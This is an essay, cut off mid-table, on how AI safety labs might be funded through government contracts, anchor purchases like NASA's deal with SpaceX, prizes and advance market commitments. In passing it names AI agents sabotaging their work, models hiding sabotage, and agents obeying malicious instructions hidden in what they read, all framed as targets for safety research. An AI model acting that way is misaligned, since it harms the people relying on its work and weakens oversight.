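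The last result suggests that public funding doesn't automatically silence its recipients. But a lab can criticise the government freely and still do exactly the research the government ordered. The result may also arise because politically active organisations are better at getting public money. The first two studies are more relevant to mission drift, although they cover welfare and charity work, where a funder's priorities may matter less than in defence research.

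SRI's early failure to avoid federal contracts is more direct evidence, though it is only one case. A safety lab could adopt a similar rule against, say, weapons contracts. The rule would last longer if the lab had a year's salaries in the bank before it started bidding.

### Would the same model work for AI safety?

The Good Science Project's *A Scrappy Complement to FROs* argues for founding more organisations like BBN. A focused research organisation (FRO) raises a large sum at the start to pursue one technical goal, but few founders can raise that much. A new BBN could begin with less and move towards its founder's goal one contract at a time, using each project to build skills for the next. This model worked for BBN, which did important research on time-sharing, networks and speech without a rich patron or a mass-market product.

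Much depended on the customer. Heart remembers some defence agencies, ARPA above all, as having many very able people who treated BBN's researchers as colleagues. He remembers others as bureaucratic and distant. A good customer could see the value of an idea before it had an obvious use, and BBN could influence what such a customer asked for. A government that wants good safety research from contractors would need officials who can recognise the value of ideas that early.

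The customer also has to be able to use the results. BBN spent several years on research for the Internal Revenue Service that Heart thought could have raised tax collection substantially. The office paying for it didn't control which technology the tax service adopted, and the offices that did were feuding. BBN lobbied the agency's leaders without success, and the project ended. A safety lab could easily have the same problem if a research agency paid it to find a dangerous flaw in a model but a different department decided whether to use the model.

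Scale is the stronger objection. The first four-computer ARPANET cost about $1 million, less than $10 million in today's money, so a contractor in 1969 could do historic work for that price. SRI's 2024 revenue would fund a follower lab for about eleven weeks, or research at a frontier lab for just over five days. Contract research could therefore support a safety group of a hundred people, or even a thousand, if enough agencies wanted its work, but it couldn't pay for that group to train frontier models on its own initiative.

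A government could remove the financial limit by ordering the training run and reimbursing its full cost. The lab would then need only a normal fee, but the government would specify the model, and the contract would determine who could study it.

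## Could a government be a lab's first large customer, as NASA was for SpaceX?

NASA gave SpaceX more freedom than a cost-plus contract would have. It paid part of the cost of a rocket that SpaceX would design and own, then bought flights on it. That made NASA an anchor customer. Under the definition in the U.S. Code's *Commercial Space Competitiveness* chapter, the government buys enough to meet its own needs "so that a commercial venture is made viable". A safety lab would struggle mainly with the requirement that the venture be commercial.

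### How NASA paid SpaceX

In 2005 NASA was preparing to retire the Space Shuttle, which carried supplies to the International Space Station. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, set aside $500 million over five years to help private companies develop a replacement. *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014), NASA's history of the programme, describes how it worked.

NASA used a form of other transaction agreement, the type of contract that the Pentagon later signed with AI labs. NASA asked for the ability to deliver 8,400 kilograms of cargo a year to low orbit, and left the size of the spacecraft, the number of flights and the launch site to the companies. SpaceX's agreement of August 2006 offered $278 million in 22 instalments. NASA paid each instalment only after SpaceX reached a milestone, such as a design review, an engine test or a flight, and the amount was fixed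 whatever the work cost. Three early milestones required SpaceX to prove that it had raised its share of the money.

Congress later provided $118 million for 18 more milestones, mostly tests to reduce risk. SpaceX completed all 40 in August 2012 and received $396 million from NASA, according to *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) Program Lessons Learned* (Lindenmoyer, Horkachuck and colleagues, 2013). The company contributed another $454 million, or 53% of the combined funding. Its spacecraft first reached the station in May 2012, about two and a half years late. NASA had expected delays and tolerated them because SpaceX was making technical progress.

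NASA awarded the purchase contracts in December 2008, a year and a half before SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket first flew. It ordered 12 flights from SpaceX for $1.6 billion, or about $133 million each, and eight from Orbital Sciences for $1.9 billion, or about $238 million each. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that without NASA's support "we'd probably be limping along".

The arrangement saved NASA a lot of money. SpaceX probably built the Falcon 9 for about a quarter of what it would have cost under a cost-plus contract. In a statement published by the House Science Committee Democrats, SpaceX testified that NASA had verified an actual cost of about $300 million. Hackler puts the final cost nearer $400 million. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) put the cost by the agency's usual methods at $3.977 billion, which would mean SpaceX built the rocket for a tenth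 of the usual cost or less, but that estimate used poor data. After NASA staff visited SpaceX and corrected the data, the model gave $1.383 billion for a cost-plus contract and $443 million for a fixed-price one. About half of the difference between those two figures arises because the lower one leaves out the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for surprises.

### The company that couldn't raise its share

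NASA's other choice in 2006 was Rocketplane Kistler, which had bought a failing company with a partly built reusable rocket. By 2004 that company had finished 75% of the rocket's hardware and 85% of its design. NASA offered Rocketplane Kistler $207 million on condition that it raised about $500 million itself.

The company passed its first technical reviews on schedule but found only $300 million, including $200 million that a Canadian pension fund was willing to invest. NASA extended the deadline, then ended the agreement in October 2007 after paying $32 million. Four months later it gave the remaining $170 million to Orbital.

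Rocketplane Kistler blamed its failure to raise enough money on NASA's refusal to promise that it would buy any flights. While the company was looking for investors, NASA extended a contract with Russia for $719 million and indicated that it might buy only three flights from American suppliers. The mortgage crisis then frightened off lenders. Alan Lindenmoyer, who managed the programme, agreed that NASA shouldn't expect companies to raise money from financial markets unless it was willing to commit to buying their services. SpaceX and Orbital got that commitment 14 months after Rocketplane Kistler lost its place in the programme.

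The way NASA chose its partners should worry a safety lab. Alan Marty, a venture capitalist NASA hired as an adviser, taught its engineers that a company's ability to raise money mattered even more than its technical ability. Investors want a return, and Rocketplane Kistler's owner recalled hedge funds asking for 15%. A government that copied the scheme would therefore favour labs with good commercial prospects. Donors could replace investors for a small lab, but covering 53% of a follower lab's $2 billion a year would require more than $1 billion in donations annually.

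### What made it work

NASA could easily tell whether it had got what it paid for, because the cargo either reached the station or didn't. In 2010 the programme needed only 14 people, plus about ten more for technical help, to oversee the two cargo agreements and five others.

NASA would also need cargo deliveries for as long as the station operated. That need grew when President Obama cancelled the agency's moon programme in 2010, and by 2011 NASA was telling Congress that it depended on the cargo companies. Governments will need secure software and tests of new AI models for at least as long, but their exact requirements will change much faster. SpaceX took almost six years from its first agreement to its first delivery, and an AI model built to a six-year-old specification would be useless. A government would have to order a continuing service and update the specification every few months.

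Prices also change quickly. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. An agency that agreed to a fixed price per token for ten years would soon be paying far more than other customers, and would try to end the contract.

NASA can cancel most contracts at will, but it could withdraw from its development agreement with SpaceX only if SpaceX failed to perform, both sides agreed, or something outside NASA's control intervened, such as Congress withholding the money. For anchor purchases, the U.S. Code's *Anchor tenancy and termination liability* section lets NASA promise compensation if it cancels, up to the full remaining payments. A similar clause would be valuable to a lab that earned most of its income from one agency,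 because the lab could survive a dispute long enough to find other customers.

However, a company that invests before it has signed a contract is exposed to changes in government policy. Several firms have invested in private space stations because NASA said it would be a customer. In March 2026 NASA proposed building a government-owned core module instead, and on 1 June it dropped the idea after the industry objected, according to the National Space Society (2026). An article in The Space Review argued that the proposal would undermine companies that had invested billions pursuing a goal NASA had set.

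Because NASA had two suppliers, it lost little when Rocketplane Kistler failed. A government with only one supplier has to keep that supplier in business. The US military had a worse experience than NASA with United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin that long dominated its satellite launches. According to a statement on SpaceRef, the company received a subsidy of more than $1 billion a year for its fixed costs, even if it never launched a rocket. The statement favours SpaceX, a direct rival, so the figure may have been chosen to make United Launch Alliance look bad.

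In early 2014 NASA was still the only buyer of cargo deliveries to orbit, but SpaceX and Orbital had found other customers for their rockets, which could also launch satellites. A safety lab would similarly need to build something for the government that was useful to somebody else.

Private space stations have not yet found commercial customers. NASA's *Staying in Low Earth Orbit* (2026) reports that more than 25 years of commercial research in orbit have produced no breakthrough products, and that the government still subsidises every attempt. NASA had hoped to be one of many customers, but now expects to be the main one and can't afford two stations. *NASA Changes Course on Commercial Space Stations*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that there was never a real market without NASA's money and that nobody should be surprised. The industry still says there will be a market.

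### What a safety lab could sell

The table applies these conditions to three services a government might buy. A secured model would run in the government's own data centres, with strong protection against theft and a full record of how the lab trained it.

| Service | Can the buyer test it? | Will the need last? | Are there other suppliers? | Who else might buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secured models for government use | Security and performance, yes; hidden flaws from training, no | Yes, but each model dates within months | Many | Allied governments, and companies if the lab allows it |
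| Defence of critical software | Yes, engineers can confirm each flaw and each repair | Yes | Frontier labs and security firms | Banks, hospitals, utilities and cloud companies |
| Evaluation of other labs' models | Partly, since a clean result may mean poor testing | As long as labs release new models | A few | Insurers and large buyers of AI |

Defence of critical software fits best. The National Security Agency's use of Mythos shows demand for such work. But a model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. A government contract would pay a safety lab to improve one of a model's more dangerous abilities, and the work would do little to explain why models misbehave.

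Secured models would give the lab a frontier or near-frontier model to study, but the lab would face competition. The Pentagon already has eight companies on its classified networks, and OpenAI and Google can spread the cost of their research over hundreds of millions of other users. A lab that served only agencies would have to charge more for a model that was probably no better. It would need to offer something its rivals wouldn't, such as letting the government's own scientists examine the weights and training data.

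Of the three markets, evaluation is closest to the work a safety lab already wants to do, and it doesn't require the lab to train a model. But it is the smallest market, and the lab would depend on other developers for access to models.

### How much a government would have to buy

A lab has to deliver what it sells, so only part of the price can go to research. If delivery takes a share *d* of the price, the lab needs sales equal to its research costs divided by (1 − *d*). Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used about 40% of its compute to serve customers in 2025. A lab with a few government customers might need only 20% for this.

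The last column of the table below shows the cash a lab would need to cover its research while waiting to be paid, if the government set about one milestone a quarter, as NASA did.

| Type of lab | Research costs per year | Yearly sales needed if delivery takes 20% | Yearly sales needed if delivery takes 40% | Three months of research costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research group | $50 million | $63 million | $83 million | $13 million |
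| Follower lab | $2 billion | $2.5 billion | $3.3 billion | $500 million |
| Frontier lab | $30 billion | $38 billion | $50 billion | $7.5 billion |

A research group could reach its total with a few evaluation contracts. The follower lab would need a large government purchase, but there is a precedent. US agencies provided 20.9% of SpaceX's $18.7 billion revenue in 2025, or about $3.9 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026). The agencies would have to spend almost as much on a follower lab, which is five to seven times what Anthropic expected from all its public-sector customers in March 2026.

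A frontier lab would need ten to thirteen times what government agencies paid SpaceX. NASA's development funding for SpaceX and its first order from the company totaled about $2 billion, which would pay for 24 days of research at a frontier lab.

### An anchor customer is supposed to bring in others

These sums assume that the government is the only buyer, which defeats the purpose of an anchor purchase. Before NASA signs one, US law requires it to identify customers outside the federal government and confirm that private capital is at risk. The venture's long-term survival must also not depend on "a continued Government market". A lab that wanted public money to avoid commercial sales would find it very hard to meet those conditions. The law covers only NASA and the federal weather and oceans agency, so the Pentagon could set different terms, but any finance ministry would ask when the payments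 would end.

SpaceX did what the law intends. The government's share of its revenue fell from 25.2% in 2023 to 20.9% in 2025, though Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) notes that the share would probably be higher if the total didn't include xAI and the social network X. If a follower lab also got about a fifth of its revenue from the government, it would need only $500 million to $700 million a year from that source, but it would have to sell about $2 billion or more to everyone else. It would then be a commercial lab that had started with a government order. A few years without much commercial pressure might still be worth having, particularly if the lab used them to establish rules that later investors couldn't easily change.

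A lab could instead choose to sell only to governments. Orbital is a partial precedent, because NASA alone has provided between 20% and 80% of its revenue at different times. Such a lab wouldn't need to keep consumers chatting or attract advertisers. If it sold to several countries, it could also survive losing one.

A lab with a government as its first large customer would still have to keep up with the commercial labs, because officials would compare its model with the latest from OpenAI or Google each time a contract came up for renewal. The lab would therefore be under pressure to release new models quickly and spend its money on making them more capable, which is much the same pressure that public funding was supposed to remove.

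The customers would also change what the lab studied. Defence and intelligence agencies are likely to be the largest buyers, and they want models that perform well on military tasks and rarely refuse requests. They also have good reasons to pay for some safety work, including protection against theft, monitoring of AI agents and tests for sabotage hidden in a model. A lab could do useful research on all of these, but a five-year study of how models develop their own goals would be harder to justify. If the work involved a classified model, the lab might not be able to share its findings with other labs.

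The lab could protect some of its research by negotiating for it at the start. NASA let SpaceX keep nearly all the rights to its inventions because NASA wanted the company to use them elsewhere. A safety lab could ask for the right to study its own models and publish the results, and to spend a fixed share of the contract price on research of its choice. A 10% share would give a follower lab $250 million to $330 million a year for that research, more than twice what the main British, Canadian and German safety programmes together pay out.

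## Can prizes finance work that needs billions of dollars in advance?

An inducement prize pays nothing until somebody wins, and competitors choose their own methods and cover their own costs. NASA, by contrast, paid part of SpaceX's costs years before the first delivery. Prizes work well for research that costs a few million dollars, but they can't finance a frontier lab, because the lab would have to raise billions first, and most people who could supply that much would want it to sell something.

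### Why teams spend more than they can win

The Ansari XPRIZE, which ran from 1996 to 2004, offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a reusable crewed spacecraft 100 kilometres up twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams together invested over $100 million, according to XPRIZE's *Mojave Aerospace Ventures Wins The Competition That Started It All*. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, backed the winning team.

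The 26 teams together spent ten times the prize, an average of just under $4 million each. A team with one chance in 26 of winning could expect only about $385,000 from the prize, a tenth of that average, so the teams must have wanted something else as well. Challenge Works (2026), which runs such competitions itself, reviews a study of the contest by Kay, who found that publicity and credibility often mattered more than the cash. So did the hope of a market. Teams kept their patents, and the winner soon had a $250 million contract with Virgin Galactic.

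Kay concluded that the prize sped up work already under way, so some of the $100 million would probably have gone into spaceflight anyway. A $2 million competition for small rocket-powered landers, which NASA sponsored from 2006 to 2009, is more likely to have started new work, because it drew about $20 million into a narrow field where nobody had been active.

### Medals, cars and patents

The best historical evidence on prizes comes from farm machinery competitions. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) covers 15,032 inventions that competed at the Royal Agricultural Society of England's shows between 1839 and 1939. Doubling the number of cash awards attracted 23% more entrants (33% in Challenge Works' summary of the version published in 2012). Making each award larger did not attract more entrants. The average cash prize was only a third of the price of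 one machine, but the winner could advertise the society's approval.

The effect on invention is less certain. Brunt and colleagues found no clear effect on the number of patents over the whole century. They did find an effect between 1856 and 1872, when the society chose its prize categories by a fixed three-year rotation and so couldn't favour fields that were already booming. Each extra medal was associated with 8% more patents in its category, and doubling the cash with less than 1% more. Inventors didn't appear to abandon other fields to compete. *Inventing Prizes*, a more sceptical history covering Britain, France and the United States, concludes that prize systems were often poorly designed and administered.

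A medal was worth a lot to a manufacturer that had ploughs to sell. A safety lab without products would gain less from one, although a medal might help it attract donors and recruits.

*Grand Innovation Prizes* (Murray, Stern and colleagues, 2012) is an inside study of a modern competition that offered $10 million for cars that could travel 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. It drew 111 teams. Most of the teams' money came from their members and the members' friends and families, according to MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012). Three teams each spent more than they could have won, and many competitors said winning wasn't much of a motive. The organisers had to split the contest into two divisions and add two races along the way. Murray warned that governments wrongly think prizes "come for free".

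The teams that left early are more relevant to an AI lab. Bhushan surveyed them in *The incentives and disincentives of innovation prizes* and found that they had expected the competition to help them raise money, but they couldn't raise enough. Friends and family can sometimes pay for a prototype car, but not for training a frontier model.

### When does a prize beat a contract?

Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, shaped the economic debate by comparing patents, prizes and research contracts. The choice among them depends largely on what the sponsor knows. With a patent, the sponsor doesn't need to know what an invention is worth, because buyers decide. However, the inventor can charge a monopoly price that some people can't afford. A prize can avoid the monopoly price if the invention becomes free for anyone to use, but the sponsor has to choose the amount. If the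 prize is too small, nobody competes, and if it is too large, too many teams duplicate each other's work. A contract lets the sponsor limit this duplication by choosing who does the work.

According to Challenge Works, Wright's model favours prizes when the problem is hard but not wildly speculative, few people can do the research, and the sponsor has a good idea of its value. It favours contracts for predictable work. AI safety fits neither description well. Few people can do the research, which suits a prize, but no government knows what a given advance would be worth.

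Later work pays more attention to who should carry the risk. Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011), in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement*, argue that the riskier the research, the more of its cost the buyer should cover in advance or firmly promise to pay. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, conclude that when firms differ in ability, the best scheme combines fixed payments with prizes. Che, Iossa and Rey (2017), in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, would add a contract to carry out the winning idea, and favour the inventor for that contract if the idea is valuable enough. NASA's arrangement with SpaceX was fairly close to this, and very different from a single payment at the end.

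### How large would the prize have to be?

Suppose a team must spend *C* now and has a probability *p* of winning a prize *P* after *T* years. Its backers could earn a yearly return *r* on similar investments, so their money would otherwise grow to *C*(1 + *r*)^*T*. On average the team will win *pP*. The backers will take part only if that is at least as much, which means that

*P* ≥ *C*(1 + *r*)^*T* / *p*

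Ten billion dollars is five years' spending for a follower lab, or four months of research at a frontier lab. If a goal costs that much and takes five years to reach, backers who want 20% a year need their $10 billion to become $24.9 billion. With a 30% chance of winning, the prize must be about $83 billion. The 66 modern prizes on which Brennan and colleagues collected data were worth about $230 million in total.

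The calculation assumes that the team spends everything at the start, that a losing team has nothing left to sell, and that the government is certain to pay. It also treats 20% as the average return across wins and losses. Venture investors often quote a target that already allows for failures, and dividing by *p* as well would count the same risk twice. The hedge funds that Rocketplane Kistler approached wanted a 15% return, which would lower the prize to $67 billion.

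The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Smallest prize that would attract backers |
|---|---|
| None | $83 billion |
| The team spends $2 billion at the start of each year | $60 billion |
| Backers accept 10% a year | $54 billion |
| Backers want only their money back, on average | $33 billion |
| The work leaves the team with something worth $15 billion, win or lose | $33 billion |
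| The team spends $2 billion a year, and the government repays it at yearly milestones | $17 billion, plus up to $8 billion in milestone payments |
| Backers see a one-in-five chance that the government won't pay the winner | $104 billion |

Milestone payments help most because each one pays for the next year's work, so the backers have only $2 billion at risk. But they turn the prize into a research contract with a very large bonus. The government could now pay $8 billion and get nothing, which is the risk a prize was meant to avoid.

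Sharing the prize among several winners would also reassure backers, since each team would be more likely to win something, but it may lead to less original work. Challenge Works describes an experiment in which Graff Zivin and Lyons ran a software contest with $15,000 in prizes. Teams' designs were about 25% more novel when one winner took all the money than when ten winners shared it.

Prize winners risk being paid late or not at all. In 1714 the British government offered £20,000 for a way to measure longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s but, as Brunt and colleagues recount, had to wait until 1773 for part of the money after a bitter dispute over the conditions. Gallini and Scotchmer point out that a sponsor can easily invent reasons not to pay. Honest judges can also delay payment. In 1877 the Royal Agricultural Society withheld a gold medal because no sheaf-binding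 machine worked well enough, then awarded it a year later. In the $83 billion example, each extra year of waiting would add a fifth to the prize needed.

A government could pay the teams under contract instead. If three of these teams compete for the prize, each with a 30% chance of winning, there is a 90% chance that the government has to pay it. Its expected payment in the fifth year is then about $75 billion, which is worth $61 billion today if the government can borrow at 4%. Contracts with all three teams would cost $30 billion. The prize costs about twice as much because it relies on private money at 20% rather than public money at 4%.

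The prize might still be worth the extra cost if officials were bad at choosing teams, or if competition made the researchers more than twice as productive. If the work took one year instead of five, the prize would cost only 15% more than the contracts. Prizes therefore suit quick projects much better than slow ones.

### The investors come back

Few banks would lend $10 billion against a 30% chance of a prize, so a new lab would have to sell shares. If it lost, as it would seven times out of ten, its main asset would be an expensive AI model, and its investors would want it to start selling access. A lab that entered the competition to avoid commercial pressure would then probably become a commercial lab.

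Winning the prize doesn't remove the commercial pressure either, because the investors still own their shares. They would have been thinking about sales from the start, since a sellable model is the most obvious asset that could be worth $15 billion to a losing team. Reputation was valuable to the XPRIZE teams largely because it could bring in customers and investors.

Galasso, Mitchell and Virag argue, in a paper that Challenge Works summarises, that a prize winner should keep its patent. They say that competitors neglect whatever the prize rules can't measure, but that a winner with a patent has a reason to work on qualities such as ease of use, because customers will reward them. For a safety lab, though, this would bring back the customer influence it wanted to escape, and customers may not notice safety problems that the rules also missed.

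An established lab could enter without raising new money. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count, enough to pay for the $10 billion attempt several times over. A very large prize would therefore tend to go to a company that already sells products. A charitable backer could fund a new lab without asking for its money back, but then the donation would be financing the research and the prize would be a bonus.

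### What AI prizes have bought

The largest recent government prize for AI avoided the financing problem on a small scale by paying teams before the final. From 2023 to 2025, DARPA and its health counterpart ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, counts 42 entrants and seven finalists. After the semifinal in August 2024, DARPA (2024) announced $2 million for each finalist, enough to pay five researchers $400,000 each for the year before the final. The top three then won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

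The finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. A team from three universities and Samsung's research arm won, and a small New York company came second. All seven finalists agreed to release their systems as open source.

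DARPA got this for $22.5 million partly because other companies had already paid to train the models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for their models. Trail of Bits (2025), the runner-up, says the winner spent about $103,000 on computing and model queries and that it spent under $40,000 itself, out of budgets given to the teams. The prize paid for software built around existing frontier models, and funding a new model would have required a much larger budget.

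The ARC Prize, a private competition, has attracted many more people with less money. Its puzzles test whether an AI system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The first contest, in 2020, offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By 2024 the prize money had passed $1 million, but the number of teams had grown only by about half, to 1,430. This fits the Victorian evidence that entrants respond weakly to the size of a prize, although interest in AI also grew a great deal in those years.

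In 2025 the organisers offered $700,000 to any team that scored 85% on a harder set of puzzles, under rules set out in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams and a best score of 24%, so nobody won the grand prize. The top team, from the chip company NVIDIA, received $25,000. Entries had to run offline on four modest chips, which gave small teams a fair chance and excluded commercial models. The competition has produced useful ideas, including ways for a model to keep learning from the puzzle it is solving, and winners have to publish their methods.

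The ARC Prize's organisers also learned that its smaller prizes weren't enough to make venture-funded start-ups or large corporate labs share their work. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) lists at least seven efforts to solve the puzzles by organisations with more than $1 million in funding, some of which had changed their research plans to do so. The benchmark had evidently influenced more research than the prize money could have paid for.

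A mathematics prize also failed to attract the frontier labs. In 2023 the trading firm XTX Markets created a $10 million fund, including $5 million for the first openly shared AI model to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, but neither company was competing for the prize. Sharing its model would have cost either company far more than $5 million.

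Prizes for safety research have been smaller still:

- In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit unrelated to the ARC Prize, asked for ways to make a model reveal what it knows even when people can't check the answer. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000.
- The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 offered up to $250,000 for tasks that larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The judges awarded eleven prizes of $5,000 and none of the larger ones.
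- SafeBench, which the Center for AI Safety ran in 2024 and 2025, divided $250,000 among eight new safety tests. One of them measures whether AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they are reading.

One person or a small team can produce a proposal or a test like these in weeks or months, so nobody needed investors. The judges had to rely heavily on their own opinions because there is no agreed measure of whether an alignment idea works. Open competitions also suit problems that nobody knows how to approach. In a study reviewed by Challenge Works, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani examined 9,661 software contests and found that adding competitors made each competitor try less hard, but still improved the best entry on problems that drew on several fields.

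A prize can be a very good deal for its sponsor. If each of the 197 proposals took a week to write, the Alignment Research Center got almost four years of work for the cost of employing one researcher for eight months, though much of that work was probably of little use. Most of it also earned nothing, which is discouraging for a lab that needs an income. Even if a research group with a budget of $50 million a year won every award in the AI Cyber Challenge, the $22.5 million would last it less than six months.

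## Could an advance market commitment pay for AI safety?

Unlike a prize, which is paid once, an advance market commitment pays for each unit of a new product that customers take, up to a limit, at a price the sponsor sets before the supplier invests. A government could probably use one to buy some safety products, especially proofs that important software is correct. It would work badly for the hardest research, because nobody can yet specify what the government would be buying.

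An advance market commitment is meant to solve the hold-up problem. Suppose a lab could develop a tool that catches AI agents sabotaging their work. Development would cost $100 million, copies would cost almost nothing, and the tool would be worth $150 million to the government, its only likely customer. Once the lab has spent the $100 million, it can't recover the money by refusing to sell, so it will accept any price that is better than nothing. If the two sides bargain equally well, they split the $150 million. The lab then gets $75 million and loses $25 million, so a lab that expects this won't develop the tool. If the government instead made a binding commitment beforehand to pay $110 million for a working tool, the lab would make $10 million and the government would gain $40 million.

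*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) works out the general case. A firm that can win a share *β* of the gains in bargaining treats each dollar it sinks into a factory as though it cost 1/*β* dollars. A firm that expects half the gains acts as if building cost twice as much and so builds too little, and a firm with no bargaining power builds nothing.

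A donor's promise to buy a product only helps if the donor can't easily back out. In the model, the donor puts the money in an account that can't be used for anything else. If the donor could take back whatever it didn't spend, it would bargain just as hard as it would without the commitment, and the firm would have no more reason to invest. Giving the firm a right to sue would also make the promise credible. Even with the money locked up, the two sides may bargain over the sale, and then the firm expects to keep only part of the fund. A firm that keeps half, and would otherwise just break even on making and selling the product, needs a fund twice the size of its research costs to recover them.

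### A vaccine that already existed

Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed advance market commitments in 2004 for diseases such as malaria, where research was still far from producing a vaccine. The first donors, five countries and the Gates Foundation, chose an easier target. In 2007 they pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was then killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries.

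Gavi, the international vaccine alliance that ran the scheme, asked manufacturers to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. Gavi and the countries paid that price. Each manufacturer also received a share of the $1.5 billion, in proportion to its share of a target of 200 million doses a year, as an extra $3.50 on its early doses. Pfizer and GSK each began by promising 30 million doses a year, which works out as follows:

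- Thirty million is 15% of the target, so each company could claim $225 million from the fund.
- At $3.50 a dose, the $225 million would top up about 64 million doses, or a little over two years' supply.
- Each company would get $7 for those doses and at most $3.50 for the other 236 million.
- Over ten years it would receive up to $1.275 billion, an average of $4.25 a dose.

The fund therefore supplied less than a fifth of each contract's value, and Gavi's normal purchases supplied the rest. A safety product without such a buyer would need a commitment that covered nearly the full value of its contract.

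Tying each company's share to the supply it promised was important. In the theory, a fund that only pays a subsidy per dose gives a monopolist no reason to build a bigger factory, because the monopolist can collect the same money from a small one more slowly, with interest.

By 2016 the pneumococcal vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries, and annual deliveries were enough for more than 50 million children. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives, but they distinguish its success from the commitment's, since nobody knows what would have happened without the fund. Their best comparison is with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. Coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the rotavirus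 pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. The comparison is reasonable, but it is only one, and the three economists helped to design the scheme.

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity, is much more critical. In *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), MSF points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, and that poor countries lacked it because of its price. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the fund, and their own vaccines were, according to MSF (2020), "at the brink of market entry" when the scheme began.

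The two sides hardly disagree about the timing. Kremer and colleagues also say the vaccines were in late-stage trials, and *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* (Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim, 2025) counts only one new vaccine during the scheme. It came from the Serum Institute of India, which also had substantial direct funding for the work.

They do disagree about the price. Both companies kept supplying after it fell to $2.90, so at least one of them would probably have accepted less at the start. Kremer and colleagues reply that donors should err on the generous side because a vaccine is worth so much more than it costs. They calculate that offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if there was even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse the lower price.

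So the pilot is decent evidence that a commitment leads companies to build factories for a nearly finished product, but weak evidence that it starts new research. This makes it less relevant to AI safety, where the main cost is research rather than production. A method for detecting deception may be very expensive to invent, but once it exists anyone can copy it without building a factory.

### Paying for things that don't exist yet

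The vaccine purchases of 2020 came closer to paying for an invention. Under Operation Warp Speed, the US government ordered $29.2 billion of Covid-19 vaccines. Pfizer would get about $2 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators licensed its vaccine or authorised it for emergency use. Regulators authorised the first vaccine in December 2020, seven months after the programme began.

Nagar and colleagues think the orders probably sped up the research, but with large qualifications. Every company already knew that the world wanted a Covid vaccine, the government was also paying for research directly, and the vaccines relied on decades of earlier public science. A commitment for AI safety would have much less to build on, because there is no comparable demand from customers.

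Carbon removal is a better parallel because hardly anybody needs to buy it for their own benefit and many of the methods are still experimental. In 2022, Stripe, Google and other companies set up a fund, Frontier, to commit to buying carbon removal in advance. The fund is unrelated to frontier AI, although two of its buyers, Google and Anthropic, develop frontier models. According to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026), the new money brings the total commitment to $1.8 billion.

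Frontier pays young and mature suppliers differently. A team still testing its technology can get roughly $250,000 to $1.5 million up front, as an early purchase or partly as a research grant. A company ready to expand can get a contract for $10 million to $50 million, which pays an agreed price per ton if and when the company removes the carbon. The small payments are push funding, and Frontier evidently thinks its youngest suppliers couldn't survive on a promise of later payment.

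By October 2026 the fund had contracted to buy about 1.84 million tons for $679 million, or $370 a ton. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5%, according to Frontier's *Progress*. More than two-thirds of that had arrived since the previous November, so deliveries were speeding up. Frontier expects delays and thinks some tons may never arrive. If that happened on the larger contracts, the buyers would lose little, but the suppliers' investors would lose heavily.

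When a commitment ends, the supplier needs other customers. Microsoft has bought about 37 million carbon removal credits, or 75% of all removal by engineered methods, according to *科技巨頭押寶碳移除 Frontier聯盟加碼注資* (2026), a report from Taiwan's national news agency, CNA. This year Microsoft told some of its start-up suppliers that it was pausing further purchases, because it may already have enough credits to meet its climate target. A safety lab that expanded to serve one government's commitment could also lose its main customer.

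### What would the government be buying?

A commitment needs four things:

- **A written specification.** The vaccine donors had a list of minimum technical criteria that a product had to meet.
- **A judge.** An independent committee decided whether each vaccine met those criteria.
- **A unit of sale.** Buyer and seller can set a price per dose or per ton, and count what arrives.
- **Money that is legally tied up.** The World Bank held the donors' payments and passed them to Gavi under the scheme's terms.

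Any government that can pass a budget could arrange the last of these, although Kremer and colleagues note that budget rules rarely allow promises without an end date. The other three depend on the product, and the table applies them to three things an AI safety lab might sell.

| Product | Specification | Judge | Unit of sale | How a supplier could pass without helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
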